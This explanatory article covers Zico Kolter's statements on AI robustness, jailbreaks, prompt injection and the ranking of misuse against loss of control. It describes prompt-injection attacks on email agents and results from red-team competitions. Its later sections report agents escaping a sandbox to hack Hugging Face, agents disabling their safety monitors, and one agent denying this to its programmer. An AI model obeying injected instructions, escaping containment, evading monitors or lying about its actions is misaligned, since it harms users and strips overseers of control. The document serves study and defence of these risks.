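# Zico Kolter's public statements on AI risk, robustness and safety priorities

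## Who Zico Kolter is and where he has spoken

Zico Kolter is a computer scientist who studies how people can deliberately make AI systems fail. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and heads its Machine Learning Department. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and sells software to protect them. He has been on OpenAI's board since August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can delay the release of a model. Between 2023 and 2026, he gave talks and interviews about why AI systems that people can manipulate are dangerous, which dangers matter most, and what AI companies should do about them.

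Kolter began studying AI as a first-year student at Georgetown University in the early 2000s. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...* (2025), an Associated Press interview, he recalled that researchers then preferred the name "machine learning" because "AI" stood for an older field that had promised too much. He finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2010, spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and joined Carnegie Mellon in 2012. When he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, The Bradford Era (2024), a Pennsylvania newspaper, described him as the "newly named" director of his department. He has also worked in industry, first as chief data scientist at the business-software company C3.ai and later at the engineering group Bosch.

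### Work before chatbots

Most of Kolter's earlier research concerned robustness, which is how well a model behaves as intended when someone tries to make it fail. The standard test case in the 2010s was the image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Researchers had found that they could make a classifier mistake a cat for a lorry by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is an adversarial attack, an input designed to make a model behave in a way its developer meant to prevent.

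One defence is to train the classifier on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. That leaves open whether a new kind of alteration will work, and researchers repeatedly broke defences that had looked sound. Kolter worked on defences that come with a mathematical guarantee. Write x for the picture, f(x) for the label the classifier gives it, and δ for the attacker's change. A guarantee for that picture is a proof that

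f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change and ε is a fixed limit, for instance the most by which the attacker may shift any one pixel. The proof covers every change within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of yet. It does not cover a larger change, or one that the chosen measure of size fails to capture.

When OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board, it credited him with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* makes the same claim in almost the same words, so the two count as one source. Both also mention his work on neural networks that solve a classical optimisation problem inside one of their layers. The output of such a network has to obey a fixed rule.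 For example, a network that plans electricity supply could never plan to send more power down a line than the line can carry. Kolter's biography for a 2023 workshop on adversarial machine learning, *Zico Kolter*, lists energy as one of the fields in which he applied his work.

In 2023, Kolter turned to chatbots, and his team showed how to generate attacks on them automatically. In a talk to AI safety researchers, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023), he joked, "I thought I was finally out" of the subject.

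### How a chatbot learns to refuse, and what can go wrong

In the same talk Kolter briefly explained how developers train a chatbot. They first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of internet text. He guessed that this text came to about 10 trillion tokens, but he did not work at the companies concerned. The model learns many things from it that the developer does not want repeated. The developer therefore trains the model further on a smaller, more specialised collection, with examples of following instructions, of answers people prefer, and of dangerous requests refused with an apology and a "no". From a limited number of these refusals, the model learns to refuse other harmful requests, including ones it has not seen in training. This works well in ordinary use, although the dangerous information is still in the model.

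Developers often add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and they monitor how people use the model. The training, the filters and the monitoring together make up a model's safeguards.

*NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) describes Kolter jailbreaking OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in front of an audience. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should make it refuse. For example, a chatbot may decline to explain how to hotwire a car, then explain it after the user words the request unusually.

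In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Kolter used his own inbox as an example in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (Kolter, 2025), a public conversation with Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research. He would like an AI system to read and answer his email, but a stranger could send a message telling it to forget its instructions and forward the university's acceptance letters.

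The danger grows with agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Kolter explained the conditions for harm using the "lethal trifecta", a scheme he credited to the programmer Simon Willison. The agent must take in material from unvetted sources, have access to private information, and be able to send that information out. An email assistant meets all three conditions. An agent that reads the open web and writes reports, but has no access to private information, has little to leak.

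Robustness means much the same thing for a chatbot as for an image classifier, except that the attacker uses words. Suppose a shop wants its customer-service bot to talk about orders and refunds but never write computer code. The bot is robust in this respect if it follows that rule however hard a customer pushes. A bot that works well for polite customers may still not be robust.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A restaurant owner who has a chatbot write a hundred fake reviews of a rival is misusing it in a small way. Kolter is concerned with more serious cases, such as biological weapons and attacks on computer networks. Misuse often involves a jailbreak, but a model with weak safeguards may help a malicious user without one.

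Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. An example would be an office agent that kept restarting itself from hidden copies each time the staff switched it off, until they gave up. An agent that sends the wrong file to a client has made a mistake, and Kolter told Shlegeris that he does not count mistakes of that sort as loss of control.

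### Gray Swan and the OpenAI board

Gray Swan grew out of research that Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, another Carnegie Mellon professor and now the company's chief executive, had carried out for over a decade. The name refers to an unlikely event that people can nonetheless see coming. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, the company's own announcement, describes three products:

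- Arena is a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. This kind of testing by simulated attack goes by the name of red teaming. Fredrikson told Latent Space that many of the challenges come from AI labs and that successful attackers win prize money.
- Shade is an AI system that does the same work automatically.
- Cygnal is a filter that sits between the user, the model and the model's tools. It checks incoming text for attacks and outgoing actions for breaches of rules that the customer has written, such as a ban on touching a certain database.

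Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal. Kolter told Shlegeris that the large AI labs pay for testing, but that he expected them to build robustness into their own models. He said other businesses buy protection, and each has its own idea of what its AI system must not do.

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors. It then had over 20 customers, and Link counted 11 recent system cards (the reports developers publish about new models) that cited its tests. OpenAI introduced Kolter in 2024 as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. Datadog's conference biography, *Zico Kolter*, listed him as adviser and co-founder in 2025, and by 2026 he was chief scientist and co-founder.

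OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment to its board on 8 August 2024 and immediately put him on the SSC. In September it removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, from the committee, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, and made Kolter its chair. He still held that position two years later. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had since advised the US government on AI, joined the committee in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

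Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee and co-founded Gray Swan. Link names OpenAI among the companies that use Gray Swan's platform, so OpenAI relies on Gray Swan for some of its safety testing.

### The main statements

- December 2023: Kolter spoke on attacks against chatbots at the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI held just before NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.
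- September 2024: Stebbings (2024), in *Zico Kolter*, interviewed him for 20VC, a podcast about venture capital, less than a month after he joined OpenAI's board.
- February 2025: Kolter talked with Shlegeris before an audience of AI developers, security specialists and policy experts. FAR.AI lists the session under *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025).
- April 2025: WIRED magazine published an interview with him.
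- April 2025: Kolter's *Building Safe and Robust AI Systems* was an invited talk at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main research conferences in machine learning.
- October 2025: He was the guest in Carnegie Mellon University's *Guiding a Safe Future for AI* (2025), a two-part episode of the university's own podcast. Carnegie Mellon University released the parts two weeks apart.
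- November 2025: O'Brien interviewed him for the Associated Press, days after OpenAI had reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its new corporate structure.
- May 2026: He appeared on the MAD Podcast, which the investor Matt Turck hosts.
- June 2026: He and Fredrikson appeared together on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, shortly after Gray Swan had raised its money.

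### How to weigh them

Kolter does not speak for OpenAI in these interviews, though his views and the company's can be hard to separate. When Shlegeris asked him in February 2025 how the world should deal with the risks of AI, he began with the plans that "we" had already made public. Shlegeris asked for his own opinion, and Kolter agreed to give it. His seat on the board also limits what he can say. Shlegeris asked how likely it was that OpenAI was already running an agent on a machine that held the agent's own weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Kolter started to say that he probably could not answer, then said that there was no such system "as far as I'm aware".

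Kolter has disclosed less about the work of the SSC. O'Brien asked whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, and Kolter declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal doesn't show whether the committee has ever intervened. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed "a good choice to be running this".

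Kolter has more expertise in some of his subjects than in others. He told Shlegeris that he does far more research on manipulation and misuse than on loss of control, and he said on Latent Space that he was not a core figure in the study of what goes on inside models. Nearly all his statements were unscripted, and the transcripts contain errors. The Latent Space transcript, for example, attributes to Kolter a host's remark about why "we reached out to you".

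Kolter also has a commercial interest in the subject. Gray Swan gains customers when businesses believe that AI systems are open to attack and that the developers' safeguards will not be enough for them. He made that case on Latent Space, saying that new platforms tend to give rise to separate security companies and that "the demand is only going to grow". His claims that particular attacks work are easier to rely on, because other researchers can try the attacks. Some of his statements do not help the business. He told Shlegeris that the labs' models were becoming more robust, and that the labs would get better at adapting them to individual customers, which is the service Gray Swan sells.

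## His case that AI safeguards are brittle, and whether it still holds

In his December 2023 talk in New Orleans, Kolter argued that the safeguards on chatbots were easy to get around and that nobody knew how to fix them. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which he co-wrote, had already shown that a program could generate jailbreaks against freely available models and that many of the jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots.

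### The argument of 2023

In Kolter's view, teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does not meaningfully erase the dangerous knowledge. The developer has only "plastered over it" with a tendency not to reveal it. The refusals hold up in ordinary use, but an attacker can extract the knowledge by finding an input that the training did not prepare the model for.

Kolter expected little help from earlier research. He had spent much of the previous ten years on the same weakness in image classifiers, and he said that the field had made little or no progress. Existing defences, such as training on altered pictures, made classifiers much worse at classifying ordinary ones. Kolter said the loss was so large that "no one makes that trade-off".

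He saw the same difficulty with chatbots. A developer can add a filter, but the filter is often another language model, which an attacker can also fool. Days before the talk, Meta had released Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and Kolter's team fooled it the same day. He conceded that Meta had not designed it to withstand such attacks. He also said that his attacks on ChatGPT had stopped working about two months earlier. The chatbot would begin an answer, then stop and refuse to continue. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had blocked the attacks by adding a check on the chatbot's output, and had later removed the check because it interfered with normal use, though he could not confirm this.

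Kolter acknowledged that the weakness mattered little in chatbots of that time, which mostly recombined what was already on the internet. Anyone could find worse things there than instructions for hotwiring a car. He said the instructions he had just extracted from ChatGPT probably didn't even work, and that he still used ChatGPT "all the time for everything". But he expected the weakness to matter in far more capable models, and he thought it already mattered wherever a model reads text from strangers.

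Ordinary software mostly keeps instructions and data apart. A word processor does not carry out the sentences in a letter it opens. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, any of which can change what it does next. Kolter compared these tokens to the code a computer executes. By that comparison, a model that reads a web page is running code from whoever wrote the page. He still wanted companies to use such models where they had protections in place or had worked out that a failure would do little harm.

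The objection still partly holds for chatbots. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's response to a researcher who claimed to have jailbroken its model Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. That kind of answer does not work for prompt injection, where the attacker wants the model to do something no search engine does, such as hand over someone's private files.

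### The email assistant

In Kolter's example of the email assistant, a stranger sends a message telling the assistant to forward the university's acceptance letters. The assistant can do this because answering Kolter's mail requires access to his inbox and the ability to send messages.

The assistant has to read the message to do its job. Its developer may have put markers around incoming mail and told the model never to obey anything between them. But the markers are also text, and the model follows that rule only because of a tendency it learned in training. A message can be worded so that the model acts as if the marked part has ended or an exception applies. The assistant then finds the letters and sends them. The stranger needs no password and never touches Kolter's computer, and the assistant does only what it has permission to do.

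*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which has Kolter as a senior author, tested attacks that had to stay hidden from the user as well as succeed. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. The assistant's log would show what happened, but few people read logs that long.

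### How his view moved

By February 2025 Kolter was more hopeful. He told Shlegeris that he saw a "very good line of sight to making systems more robust", citing progress at Gray Swan and recent results from Anthropic. He still said nobody knew how to fix prompt injection.

Commercial incentives may explain part of the change. In 2023 he had described defence as a matter of economics, and few companies would accept a worse image classifier to stop attacks that rarely hurt them. He told Shlegeris, however, that nobody would buy an agent that usually works but occasionally uploads a company's private financial statements publicly, so agent developers had a clear business reason to fix the problem.

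He also called prompt injection "the single blocker" to the widespread use of agents, but companies did not wait for a fix before using them. On the MAD Podcast in May 2026, Kolter said that models had become measurably harder to break, while people were giving agents more to do and more access. A month later he told Latent Space that people use AI productively despite its vulnerabilities, just as they use ordinary software that has bugs. He thought a proof that an agent is secure was a good goal but an unlikely one, at least soon. He had sought such proofs in his earlier research on classifiers, but now wanted a better trade-off between an agent's usefulness and its security, which is also what Gray Swan offers its customers.

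Gray Swan's founders told Latent Space that they had tested OpenClaw, an agent with wide access because people run it on their own computers and connect it to their accounts. The company collected records of people using OpenClaw for many different tasks, then ran Shade, its automated attacker, against them. The founders said Shade found a successful attack in every case. Kolter said that Cygnal, the company's filter, worked well for coding agents but could not yet cover everything OpenClaw can do. He said companies also need ordinary security measures, such as running the agent in an isolated environment and limiting what it can reach.

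Most agents still have the same permissions as the person they work for, a default that Kolter expected to change soon. He said people are good at keeping work and home life apart, but agents are "extremely bad at this". He expected users to give one agent their work accounts and another their private ones.

He also worried that many agents could fail at once. Millions of people rely on agents built on a handful of models, so an attack on a popular coding agent could work on a large share of its users. This is unlike fraud against people, where a trick that fools one employee may not fool the next.

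In April 2025 he told WIRED that agents acting for different people will increasingly deal with one another, and that this calls for a new kind of game theory, the mathematical study of how parties with different aims behave towards each other. The email problem arises here too, because an agent negotiating a price has to read what the other side's agent writes, and the other side may gain by manipulating the first agent.

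### Whether robustness comes with scale

Larger models trained on more data have generally been better at most things. Kolter told Latent Space that robustness is an exception. He said models were getting better at resisting jailbreaks, but only because developers trained them for it. He first said that a model would not get safer merely by getting bigger, then corrected himself, saying only that it would not get more robust to attack.

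The largest test of this came from Gray Swan's own platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a joint paper from Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from the leading developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a specific breach of those rules for attackers to cause. In one, the attacker had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge decided whether an attack had worked, and government experts heard appeals.

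Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and hidden ones in 36.8%. These results support Kolter's view that a model is easier to manipulate through what it reads than through direct chat. A session could contain many attempts, though, and about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded.

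The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single attack made a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and for most models ten attacks were enough in nearly all scenarios. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, with large exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but showed no comparable gain in robustness.

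Dziemian and colleagues reported similar results from a later competition, held in late 2025, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to hide their instructions in material that the agent read and keep the agent's reply from revealing the attack. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found that more capable models, as measured by a set of hard science questions called GPQA Diamond, tended to be somewhat harder to attack (r = −0.31), but with only 13 models, a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3).

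Xander Davies, who leads the UK institute's red team and co-authored Dziemian's paper, drew the same conclusion in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) from a chart of robustness against GPQA scores. The chart used data from a competition held with Gray Swan and had an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Squaring Dziemian's correlation gives 0.096, so the two results probably rest on the same data.

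The pattern is clearer within one developer's range. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of three Anthropic models in the later competition, was also the hardest to attack. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Sonnet 4.5, the middle model, and 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kolter. On Latent Space, he acknowledged a small correlation but called it "a bit confounding", apparently because larger models also get more safety training. Separating the effects of size and safety training would require giving models of different sizes the same safety training and then attacking them, which neither competition did.

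Alex Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Paradigms and Robustness* (2024) that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could do better. He had joined the team behind o1, OpenAI's first such model, partly because of his own research on jailbreaks.

Wei traced many jailbreaks to conflicts between a model's training goals. Developers train a model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request in which following the instructions means sacrificing safety. Other jailbreaks work because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the earlier training on internet data. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse it in that form. An ordinary chatbot must decode the request, follow it and judge its safety all at once, while a reasoning model can draft an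 answer and consider whether it is safe before deciding whether to give it. Wei hoped that with the right kind of model, robustness "almost comes for free".

In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than the older GPT-4o. Wei said the results were far from perfect and that reasoning would not help where the developer's own rules are unclear. For example, a model has to distinguish a question about how people did something dangerous in the past from a request for help doing it now. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since a developer can change the safety training between models.

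Tests of the same model with more and less reasoning show smaller gains. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust, but that longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the few models that used reasoning in their competition, was the easiest to attack. The most successful technique was planting text that imitated a model's own reasoning, but most of the models had reasoning off, so it is unclear how well this works on models that reason. On this evidence, reasoning helps a little, but developers still have to train for robustness directly, as Kolter said.

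### How much effort an attack takes

Davies's team measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that repeatedly gets accurate, harmful help from a model across the many exchanges a dangerous project would take. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the difference as 40-fold, which the UK government presented as an improvement between model generations.

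That figure compares only two models on certain kinds of malicious request, and Davies called time a "pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes spent breaking the older model did not include inventing an attack, because his team used a public one it already knew. Protection also varied within a single model, where the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies credited the gains to targeted work by the developers, including separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations. He had seen much less progress where attackers have a model's weights and can remove its safeguards.

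By December 2025 his team had jailbroken every model it tried. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Developers now run large-scale searches for these attacks themselves. According to its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. In September, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributed the improvement to new training techniques for robustness. The gain fits Kolter's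 claim about explicit training, though OpenAI chose the tests and Kolter sits on its board.

Anthropic has also reported progress on agents, saying in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. But the model scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on other tests of coding and computer use.

A low success rate can still leave an agent exposed, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others, then 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

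1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Real attempts are not independent. In Dziemian's competition, all the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 came in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But an agent may read thousands of outside documents a day.

Another Gray Swan competition compared agents with people. Attackers could either trick a person doing tasks in a web browser or plant instructions for an agent doing the same tasks. Fredrikson told Latent Space that skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time but succeeded against a couple of the models only a handful of times. Those models' performance surprised him, but he did not conclude that they were safer than people. Some of the best models would still obey an email telling them they were in a simulation and should forward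 all future mail to a stranger, which no person would do.

Attackers are improving as well. Kolter said on Latent Space that Shade now broke models better than human experts did. Fredrikson immediately qualified this, saying it was true for particular tasks within a fixed time. Davies also expected attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improved, and thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against determined attackers. Gray Swan has repeated its prompt injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Gray Swan's next contest is a three-week hunt for successful attacks on agents as companies release them.

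## How he ranks misuse against loss of control, and who disagrees

Kolter treats prompt injection as the most immediate danger from AI, but not the gravest. In February 2025 he told Shlegeris that the dangers fall into three groups, depending on who does the harm. In manipulation, a third party turns an AI system against its own user, as in the email example. In misuse, the users do the harm. In loss of control, the AI itself does, and Kolter had in mind systems that repeatedly improve themselves until nobody can restrain them.

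He expected these dangers to arrive "in exactly that order". He still wanted people to work on all of them at once, because the later ones could do far more damage. He said it would be a mistake to spend a year fixing prompt injection and ignore everything else.

Kolter thought AI developers were rightly putting a lot of effort into addressing misuse, and probably "a little bit less" into loss of control. Misuse is hard to prevent because the same abilities have good uses. A model that knows enough biology to help with a weapon can also help with a vaccine, and one that can break into software can also find vulnerabilities that need fixing. He therefore did not want developers to remove all biology from their models. He thought they were getting better at assessing such risks but had not yet worked out the right response to each.

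He was least certain about loss of control, the danger he researches least. It had long seemed "very hypothetical" to him but was now becoming much more tangible. "Maybe I'm late to the game," he said. Other people's research on the subject, which he had thought speculative a few years earlier, no longer seemed so to him.

Kolter complained, however, that nobody could tell how much this research helps. He said AI researchers' judgements of how much any piece of work lowers "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, were "all just vibes", and he wanted ways to measure the effect. Shlegeris replied that loss of control is especially hard to study, because a model might sabotage the research and people might have only one chance to get things right. He feared that agents would become obviously powerful and rather frightening without anyone settling whether loss of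 control was a serious danger or which research would prevent it.

Kolter did not rule this out. He said he was very uncertain how events would unfold, and that his biggest concern was that people would get locked into one view of the world and not notice when the world had changed.

### From three categories to four

By October 2025 Kolter had added effects on society, including those on jobs, the economy and mental health, to his categories of risk. Such harm does not require an attacker or malicious user. For example, a lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot that works as its developer intended. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the podcast he recorded there also lists catastrophic misuse, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that people cannot control, and immediate security threats (such as prompt injection).

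The podcast's second part, Carnegie Mellon University's *Guiding a Safe Future for AI — Part 2* (2025), covered how such relationships affect vulnerable people. Kolter also discussed deepfakes and the erosion of trust in media, a subject he had raised on 20VC the year before. He presented these as existing problems that AI accelerates, and thought technology might also help solve them.

The longer list is closer to what the SSC must handle. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," Kolter told the Associated Press that November, in an interview that Fortune (2025) also published. One example in the article of a release his committee could stop was a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health.

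He again divided the risks into four categories on the MAD Podcast in May 2026. He gave no probabilities in either list, so his ranking covers when he expects each danger and how much damage it could do, but not how likely he thinks it is.

### How much autonomy companies will grant

The conversation with Shlegeris began with a question about the physicist Max Tegmark, who warns against AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. The questioner thought AI companies were trying to build such systems. Kolter answered that the companies mostly wanted generality and intelligence, which is what he understood by AGI (artificial general intelligence), and that very few were trying to give their systems full autonomy. He said developers want to limit what an agent may do to avoid building something uncontrollable. He acknowledged the possible objection that giving a system a little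 more power may end up giving it full power.

Shlegeris answered from his experience of building an agent that ran commands on his computer and made him press a key to approve each one. The obvious next step was to let it run commands without asking. He said that checking everything an agent does is unpleasant, and that it would be very annoying to do all one's work with an AI that had no more access than a barely trusted contractor. He thinks anyone who wants a lot of work out of AI will be drawn towards giving it more autonomy.

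Kolter did not think removing the key press came close to full autonomy. Shlegeris's agent used Anthropic's model Claude over the internet, so it had no access to its own weights, but this hardly affected its usefulness. Kolter said the thing to avoid was putting an agent on a machine that held the agent's weights and code.

He then asked whether Shlegeris worried more about the products that AI companies release or the systems they run internally. Shlegeris said the internal systems. Kolter agreed that companies might give those systems more autonomy to get work done with less friction, and that they received much less attention in regulation and public debate. He said they might one day become society's biggest concern, but he did not expect that "in the super near future". He was more worried about extremely capable systems being widely available for people to misuse.

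Shlegeris's forecast about access has held up. By May 2026, Kolter himself was saying that people were giving agents more to do and more access.

### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano, who joined Kolter's committee in September 2026, believes the risk of losing control of AI is already acute. He led research at OpenAI until 2021, according to Axios, on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for training chatbots on the answers people prefer.

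Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, begins his argument with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. After that, every improvement in training would produce more and better AI researchers, which could then make further improvements. Diminishing returns and shortages of computing power might slow this loop, and he called the evidence very uncertain. But he thought six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed that this would produce superintelligence.

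The other half of Christiano's argument is that developers train agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for succeeding at its tasks. The agent learns to get as much reward as it can, so it may learn to pursue goals that only roughly match what its developers wanted. An agent with such goals could benefit from undermining human control, gathering resources and covering its tracks. This had long seemed possible in theory, and he thought recent incidents had shown it was more than theoretical. Very rapid progress would make the problem harder to solve and a failure far more serious. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die".

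He estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together these figures imply that the yearly risk rises. If p is the average risk in each of the second and third years, provided that nothing has happened before, then

0.96 × (1 − p)² = 0.85, so p ≈ 5.9%.

Christiano described his estimates as subjective beliefs and did not claim to have a model that produces precise numbers. Kolter's complaint about "vibes" applies to his estimates too, but a danger can be serious long before anyone can measure it.

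Kolter and Christiano have similar views on what would help. In 2025 Kolter said that if AI progress was going to take off, he wanted to explore technical or policy measures to slow it down. Christiano wants developers to slow down where safety requires it, and thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level will take coordination between countries.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turned off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full ability. The agents escaped and broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributed much of the activity to a highly capable research model used only internally. GPT-5.6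 Sol was also involved. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to solve the tests and that it had not intended any of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses several causes, one of which was that OpenAI had given the agents difficult tasks with no safe way out.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the incident a turning point and the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed" (Toner, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, whose subcommittee is investigating OpenAI, wrote that the company had known since May that its agents were using unapproved message boards. He wrote that it restarted the tests in July without understanding what the agents were doing. International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reported that he called this "reckless".

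Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, noted that Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, which Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, described as the first reports under OpenAI's new disclosure rules.

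These events count against Kolter's view that internal systems would not soon be the chief concern. Seventeen months after he expressed it, a model that OpenAI had never released carried out much of an attack on another company. OpenAI said that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour. If so, the company was protecting outsiders better from the models it sold than from those it was still testing, which is close to what worried Shlegeris. Kolter had also relied on limits to what agents may do, and in July the agents gained access that nobody had granted them.

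*OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises a more reassuring account that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave to MIT Technology Review. He said the known escapes were accidents from a single cluster of tests in May and June, involving the same few models and flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. The company now monitored all its training runs. On the day of the interview, however, OpenAI disclosed another case in which agents had reached the public internet, the first since it took preventive measures. It had also paused training its latest models.

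The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two further cases from everyday programming work in October. An agent running GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it disabled security alerts. Another agent, running GPT-6 Astra, was copying code three days later when it took out the monitor that was watching it, and it then denied this to the programmer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public about a month before. A released model can therefore also be a danger inside the company, depending on what it can access and whether anyone is monitoring it.

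Evidence also supports Kolter's concern about widely available systems. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards, but anyone who gets past them can use it to attack those systems.

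People are also still behind most attacks. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, cited an IBM finding that AI drove one in four data breaches between February 2025 and March 2026, and an FBI estimate that Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related scams in a year. "It's the humans that we need to watch out for," the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the station. These figures support ranking misuse first among present harms, but they don't settle which danger could do more damage later. Kolter's own reason for working on loss of control early was the damage it could do later.

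OpenAI now gives internal systems more attention than it used to. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for models in research, in internal use and on public release. Models in internal use now undergo alignment tests and close monitoring.

### Whether robust models are easier to control

Kolter told Shlegeris that progress against manipulation and misuse would also make loss of control "less bad", because systems that follow directions better are easier to control. He added that this was not a full solution.

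The July incident shows the limits of his argument. No outsider had manipulated the agents and no user had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so a model that resisted every jailbreak and prompt injection might have done the same thing. Following instructions can even be part of the problem. The agent that switched off the security alerts in October had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app. OpenAI could not say whether it had followed that instruction too eagerly or was tending to evade its monitors.

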